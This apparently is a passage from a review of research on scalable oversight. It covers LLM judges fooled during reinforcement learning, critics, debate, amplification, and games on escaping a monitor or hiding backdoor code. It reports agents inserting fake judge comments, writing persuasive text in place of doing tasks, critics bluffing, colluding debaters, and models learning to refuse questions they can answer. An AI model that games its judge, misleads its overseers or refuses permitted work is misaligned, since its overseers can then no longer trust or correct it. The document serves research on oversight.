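Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern with a model that served as its own judge. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those judgments. Zhou kept its accuracy low by having it answer without working through the problems. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the share accepted did not inflate.

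In the notation above, the difference between the pass rate and the accuracy is

(1 − q)α − qβ,

which cannot exceed 1 − q.

The first term, (1 − q)α, is the share of answers that are wrong but pass, and the second, qβ, is the share that are right but fail. A judge can therefore overrate an agent most on problems the agent usually gets wrong. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time and the difference was only 9 points.

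Adding more judges helped little. Zhou tried a panel of three models from different developers that accepted an answer only if all three models accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers produced before training and 55% of those produced after it.

The judge did much better when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the agent's, and the share of wrong answers it passed fell from 72% to 1%. A judge that does this passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so α cannot exceed the rate at which it gets such problems wrong, which was 7% here. The method therefore suits a judge that can do the task itself. If a judge could solve only 30% of the problems, α could be as high as 70%, and the judge would also fail most right answers.

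### The judge's ability and the gap

An agent may fool a weaker judge because of the judge's own limited ability or because of the gap in ability between them. The difference matters to designers who train increasingly capable agents against the same judge, since this widens the gap without changing the judge.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations with 12 pairings of agent and judge. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and did not see the correct answers.

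Wang measured each judge's initial ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The "fooled fraction" is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge passes, divided by the share it rejected before the agent was trained. If a judge passes 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterward, the fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. The table gives results for the smaller agent, whose accuracy before training was 33%.

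| Judge | AUC before training | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Later fooled fraction | Agent's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |

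Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. No pairing of agent and judge raised the agent's accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage when averaged over repeated runs, although one run gained 8.5. Training on correct answers raised the larger agent's accuracy by an average of 5.4 points. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong sum in the last line.

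A direct comparison of two pairings suggests that how quickly an agent fools a judge depends more on the judge's own ability than on the gap in ability between them. The smaller agent and the 3B Qwen judge were further apart in ability than the larger agent and the 7B Qwen judge. If a wider gap protected the judge, the smaller agent should have needed at least as long to fool its judge as the larger agent did, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in less than a third of the time.

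Over all 12 pairings, the later fooled fraction correlated more strongly with the judge's AUC (−0.69) than with the gap (−0.30), but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it could solve the problems about as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than their agents. Wang notes that Zachary Kenton and colleagues did use such a judge in a 2026 experiment on debate, and found that hacking sped up when they weakened the judge further.

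### Which flaw the agent exploits first

An agent can learn to exploit a flaw in its judge only if it stumbles on that flaw during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore predict which flaw an agent will exploit first from two rates measured before training: how often the agent gives a certain kind of bad answer, and how often the judge passes it. They call the product of these rates "exposure".

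Suppose an agent gives one kind of empty answer 4% of the time, and the judge passes 30% of those answers. With 256 answers per training step, they earn about 256 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 3.1 rewards per step. The judge passes a second kind 90% of the time, but the agent gives it only 0.3% of the time, so it earns about 0.7 rewards per step. The agent is likely to exploit the first kind first, even though the judge is three times as likely to pass an answer of the second kind.

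Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems for seven judges. The model almost never gave such answers on its own, so they added 14 known kinds to its earlier fine-tuning data. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first kind it exploited had the highest exposure. The judge's pass rate alone predicted that kind in six runs, and the model's habits alone predicted it in two.

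A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether agents would exploit it. Agents exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems. They exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. As with the missed cheats in the audit experiments, GRPO reinforces a bad answer most strongly when few others in its group pass. In a group of eight answers, if the judge passes a share q of them, each passing answer has an advantage of

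√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This is about 1.9 at a pass rate of 20%, typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 at 64%, typical of the easy ones.

Designers could use these measurements to decide which flaws to fix first, but once they fix one, the agent may just exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of answer that had won an earlier run, the agent exploited another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for tricks that fooled judges, then retrained the judges to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses, but a fresh search found new tricks that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

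Exposure also predicts only which flaw takes over first. Another kind of answer can take over later if the judge passes it more often and the agent keeps producing it. Designers can calculate exposure only for flaws they can list, which is easy for empty answers but hard for fluent solutions with a mistake in the last line.

### What the agent inherits from its judge

The main danger discussed so far is a judge that accepts wrong answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that rejecting right answers can also do lasting damage. In 814 training runs, they trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

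Yue and Vance made their judges stricter because lenient judges had rewarded so many wrong answers that the models never learned to decline to answer. During training, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers a Llama model gave about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, when tested on questions not used in training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

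The model's best response was to stop answering, because refusing earned 0.5 while answering a question about a former state earned about 1/12, or 0.08. In the experiments with decimals, a model could escape a similar error by changing its format, but here the error depended on the question, which the model could not change.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. When they accepted all 12, the model refused to answer 31% of new questions about former capitals. When they rejected four, it refused 85%, and when they rejected all 12, it refused 97%. The model could still name most of the capitals. When they prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused after training with the first judge.

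The gap between types of question could also be wider in the model's refusals than in its judge's errors. One judge rejected 84% of right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained against it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss as a single judge, because the five wrongly rejected the same answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, so designers would have to check the refusal rate for each type of question.

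Verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on new questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to other questions. The judge's knowledge barely carried over either, as even training with the correct answers, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions.

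Yue and Vance therefore tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the correct answers, and the models declined to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals that they knew. The method can teach a model to act on its own uncertainty, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the model's samples share.

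### Judges that reason before scoring

Many tasks have no correct answer to check a judge against. For these, Liu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, trained agents against the smaller judges, and then used the gold-standard judge to assess the results. Some of the smaller judges scored answers immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

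Severe reward hacking occurred with every judge that scored immediately. Most agents reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold-standard judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed the hacking.

Agents trained against reasoning judges appeared to do much better. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly, then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge for that benchmark.

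When the researchers read the Llama model's answers, they found that instead of doing the tasks, it had learned to write text that persuaded judges to give it high scores. The trick worked on GPT-4.1. It also worked on the gold-standard judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to guard against it. If they had looked only at the scores, they would have thought the experiment had succeeded.

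The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Without that step, agents trained against them fooled only the judge used in training. The imitation may have passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses as well as its standards, so an agent that learned to fool one judge could also fool the other. A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict whether its agents would fool both. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, slightly higher than the 85.9 of a 4B judge that reasoned first.

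### When a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with written rubrics, using up to 12 judges. Three leading models then graded the results.

The most accurate judge was often not the best one for training. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, came within 1 point of the best judge on average and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it would cost about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper option achieved 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full set of medical tasks.

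Some cheap judges failed. Training against the weakest one left the smallest model worse than before. A Qwen3 model that judged its own answers also got worse, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of the leading models. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a designer could not have known in advance that it would do so well. They also did not repeat runs to measure the effect of chance.

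These findings conflict with those of Liu and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps, while Liu's agents took at least 700 to find their most effective trick. Plesner and colleagues also measured success with language models that graded by rubric, and did not test specifically for reward hacking. Their graders could have missed persuasive nonsense or faults that no rubric mentioned. The study shows that a cheap judge can be enough for a short training run, but not that it would remain safe in a longer one.

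### Why the experiments disagree

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreements disappear once researchers distinguish between types of error. The most important question is what the agent can do in response.

| The judge's error | The agent's best response | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | None | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy |
| Fails right answers in a certain format | Change the format | Slower learning |
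| Fails right answers to a certain kind of question | Stop answering, if that pays | Lost abilities |
| Passes scattered wrong answers | Memorise them one by one | Inflated reward, little effect on new questions |
| Passes a kind of wrong answer the agent can repeat | Repeat it | Accuracy stalls or collapses |

A judge's errors can also change as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If both of the worst rates applied at once, α + β would be 0.83 + 0.49 = 1.32, and training on those problems would make the agent worse even if it never learned to exploit the judge. Designers therefore need to measure the judge's errors on the agent's own answers throughout training, which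 requires some independent way to tell which answers are right.

Designers who have a trustworthy checker that takes too many resources to use at every step could use it for part of the training. In the experiments with decimals, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse took a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that had fooled the faulty checker.

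## Helping the overseer with critics, debate and divided tasks

Designers without a perfect checker can try to make the overseer harder to fool. They can divide a hard evaluation into parts the overseer can judge, or have a second model argue against the agent's answer. Either way, the help comes from AI systems about as capable as the agent, so the overseer doesn't have to match the agent's ability but does have to use the help well.

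### Dividing the evaluation

In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described iterated amplification, a way of building an overseer that becomes more capable as the agent does. A person who cannot answer a question alone splits it into easier questions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved model, which can answer harder questions. To provide rewards, the person and the copies score an action instead of answering a question.

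This could restore an informed overseer in the case of the plagiarised story. One person cannot compare the story with 10,000 books, but 10,000 copies of the agent can check one book each, and the person only has to review the matches they report. Such a team uses far more computation than the agent did, so it could score only a small share of episodes.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which specialised helpers assist the user in judging an agent's work. In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel, and reading every draft would take the user too long. Designers first train helpers to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. The user then uses their reports to score the novel. Each helper's job is simpler than writing a novel, so people should find it easier to judge. If a helper's work is still too hard to judge, designers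 can train more helpers to assist with that.

Both methods assume that a hard evaluation can be split into easier parts. This works for checking a story against a library, but it may not work for judging the odd network setting if no series of small steps leads to what the agent learned from past attacks. The helpers also have to report honestly, and each has to be very reliable because small errors add up over many parts. Repeating the checks helps less than it might seem, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

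### Critics and debate

A critic looks for flaws in the agent's answer and points them out to the overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

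Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue before a judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. In an early test, the judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when an honest debater and a dishonest one chose the pixels.

Debate could require much less work from the judge than a divided evaluation. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on ten facts. A complete check would cover 1,000 facts. In a debate, the critic picks the smaller claim it disputes, then one of that claim's ten supports, then a single fact, and the judge checks only that fact.

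A critic can also supply information that the agent has a reason to leave out. If the critic is a copy of the agent, it may remember the book the agent plagiarised, and it gets more reward for quoting the passage. The overseer then has to check one book instead of a whole library. But a copy knows only what the agent learned in training, not what the agent worked out during the episode. In Christiano's oracle example, a critic that cannot see the agent's reasoning has no better chance than the overseer of guessing which string the agent used.

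Even a critic that knows an answer is wrong may be unable to show why. An agent could give a 1,000-step argument with one false step, without knowing which step is false. The critic would have to pick a step at random, and 99.9% of the time the judge would see its objection fail. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument. In prover–estimator debate, a proposed remedy, the critic estimates how likely each step is to be true and does not have to name the false one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

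According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), a developer would also need a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input before debate could solve the problem of specifying a reward.

### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could stop an agent from learning to fool its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The agent started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. In the runs with a judge, the researchers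 used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In each episode, the model first acts as the generator and writes a solution. The same model then acts as the critic, with a different prompt, and writes a short critique. The judge sees the solution and the critique but not the model's reasoning in either role. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes that say the answer is right, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes say it is right, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

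| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and a verifiable reward, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas with the judge alone it fell after the peak while rewards kept rising. This matters because a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

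Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its coefficient is

(60 × 20 − 10 × 10)/√(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) ≈ 0.52.

If the judge later accepts all 70 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.35, although the number of solutions it judges correctly falls only from 80 to 75. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed high for much longer when it had a critic.

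Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

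Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell faster after the peak.

Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the generator reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. They call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal.

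Tricks that fool a judge may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, a model rewarded for right answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while a model rewarded by the judge received nearly as much reward on both. This is probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the agent's behaviour on many others.

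The comparison is based on three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one run with right answers. Training with a critic also took longer, partly because only half of each batch was used to teach the model to solve problems. The team scored only final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning could count as right.

### Critics that learn to bluff

The critic's reward is 1 − r whether or not its objections are true. When a solution is correct, a critic that confirms it may get no reward, while one that invents an error and sways a single vote gets 0.125. One version of the experiment prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

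In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer. The critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Training went similarly well under all three limits, although critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. But a word limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake.

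Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say they tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because developers would discard it after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. The critiques still disappointed them, mixing real objections with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws.

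To study a less capable overseer, the team turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, but the judge was easily swayed by the critic's bluffs, such as made-up quotations. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the verdicts more reliable, and nearly as accurate as those of the stronger judge with a critic and no reply. The reply did not help the stronger judge, so it seems to help most when a judge cannot check an objection on its own.

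Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another 2026 experiment, in which Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained a Qwen3 model in a similar way on easier mathematics problems. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious objections. The generator can improve despite such objections as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems partly explains the difference between the two experiments. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems it was given, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

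Designers could instead train a model for oversight. When Kenton and colleagues used right answers to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. A critic can therefore detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge. A model trained to classify solutions could replace the judge, but training it requires right answers.

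It is also unclear how much the critic's training matters. In the DeepMind team's early experiments, a critic that did not learn along with the generator was no better than no critic. But the team cites work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

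### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky and colleagues studied debate without any training. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. They graded the judge with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

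| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 |

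The judge's ability to solve the problems does not predict where debate helped. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. With only five pairings, the researchers could not separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general differences in capability.

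Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of right solutions it rejected changed little. This is useful for training because accepting wrong answers usually does more damage than rejecting right ones. One critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. These critics had not been trained against the judge, so they may have made fewer misleading claims for a rebuttal to expose.

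In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics problems and conclude that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. This is a problem for using critics to make up for a weak overseer, because the overseers who most need the help may be unable to use it.

People may be better than weak models at using debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference from an experiment in which each person judged a single debate. If the difference holds more widely, tests with small models as judges underestimate how much debate would help a human overseer.

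Debate has also helped judges more when they lacked information than when they lacked skill. In earlier reading-comprehension tests, it beat consultancy when the judge could not see the passage, because the debaters could quote the relevant parts. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too.

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, tried a task closer to the oversight of advanced agents. The judge had to distinguish genuine AI research code from subtly sabotaged versions, which people do poorly. Debate gave little or no improvement over a judge working alone. Dividing the task among many agents, each searching for one specific kind of sabotage, looked more promising, but the AUC increase of about 0.09 was within the noise.

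### Oversight as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger model that tries to evade it, called Houdini. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, as chess players do for their results. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

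1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a rating 400 points lower gives it a 9% chance.

A more capable model does not always play these games better. Engels and colleagues compared each model's ratings in the games with its general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same. In a game about hiding malicious code, general ability helped Houdini, who hides the code, more than the Guard, who looks for it. Stronger models were more likely to write a back door that worked, but they were no better at disguising it.

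Engels and colleagues also asked whether splitting oversight into smaller steps would help. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the Guard (the overseer) beats an equally capable Houdini (the model trying to evade oversight) 91% of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's Elo rating in either role. Against a Houdini that is 400 points more capable, the Guard has a 50% chance. If the Guard instead oversees an intermediate model 200 points more capable than itself, which then oversees the Houdini, each step has a 76% chance of success and both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps lower the chance to 56%, so two are best. If the Guard beats an equally capable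 Houdini only half the time, its chance is 9% in one step and 6% in two. More steps therefore help only when overseeing is easier than evading.

The team applied this calculation to four games, choosing the best number of steps for each and assuming the target was 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
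| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate appears far safer than the other games, but a judge who guessed would choose the correct side half the time, whereas a player acting at random in the others would almost never win. The overseer's chances of success generally fall further as the target becomes more capable.

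These figures are not forecasts for real systems. The models evaded oversight because they were prompted to, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape had succeeded. The calculation also assumes that ratings keep following the same straight lines and that the steps are independent. If an early overseer missed a flaw that later models inherited, the true chances could be lower.

### The dispute over much stronger systems

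In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long been pessimistic about alignment, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's view that aligning superintelligent systems is more or less beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, indicated strong disagreement.

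Yudkowsky had made a more specific objection to schemes like debate in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. It argues that developers cannot rely on setting AI systems against each other once those systems can reason about one another's code and coordinate. The judge in a debate would then be watching two models with the same aim.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that collusion would defeat debate. They write that even in theory, the verdict is accurate only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and using debate to keep them that way. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, training rewards a model for breaking any agreement with its opponent. But this protection is weaker if a model has acquired a goal that outweighs winning, and it does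 nothing about models that had such a goal before debate training began.

Irving's case for debate is also conditional. The 2025 safety case, which Irving co-wrote, makes success depend on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments and meeting its other requirements. In an interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, Irving described the leading companies' plans for superintelligence as some character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Asked when to slow down AI development, Irving answered "Now". So Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, but does not think the present pace is safe.

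Christiano, who helped devise both amplification and debate, said in an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. People would then have to decide whether to trust that research, and debate did little to help a judge with a similar task in the sabotage experiment.
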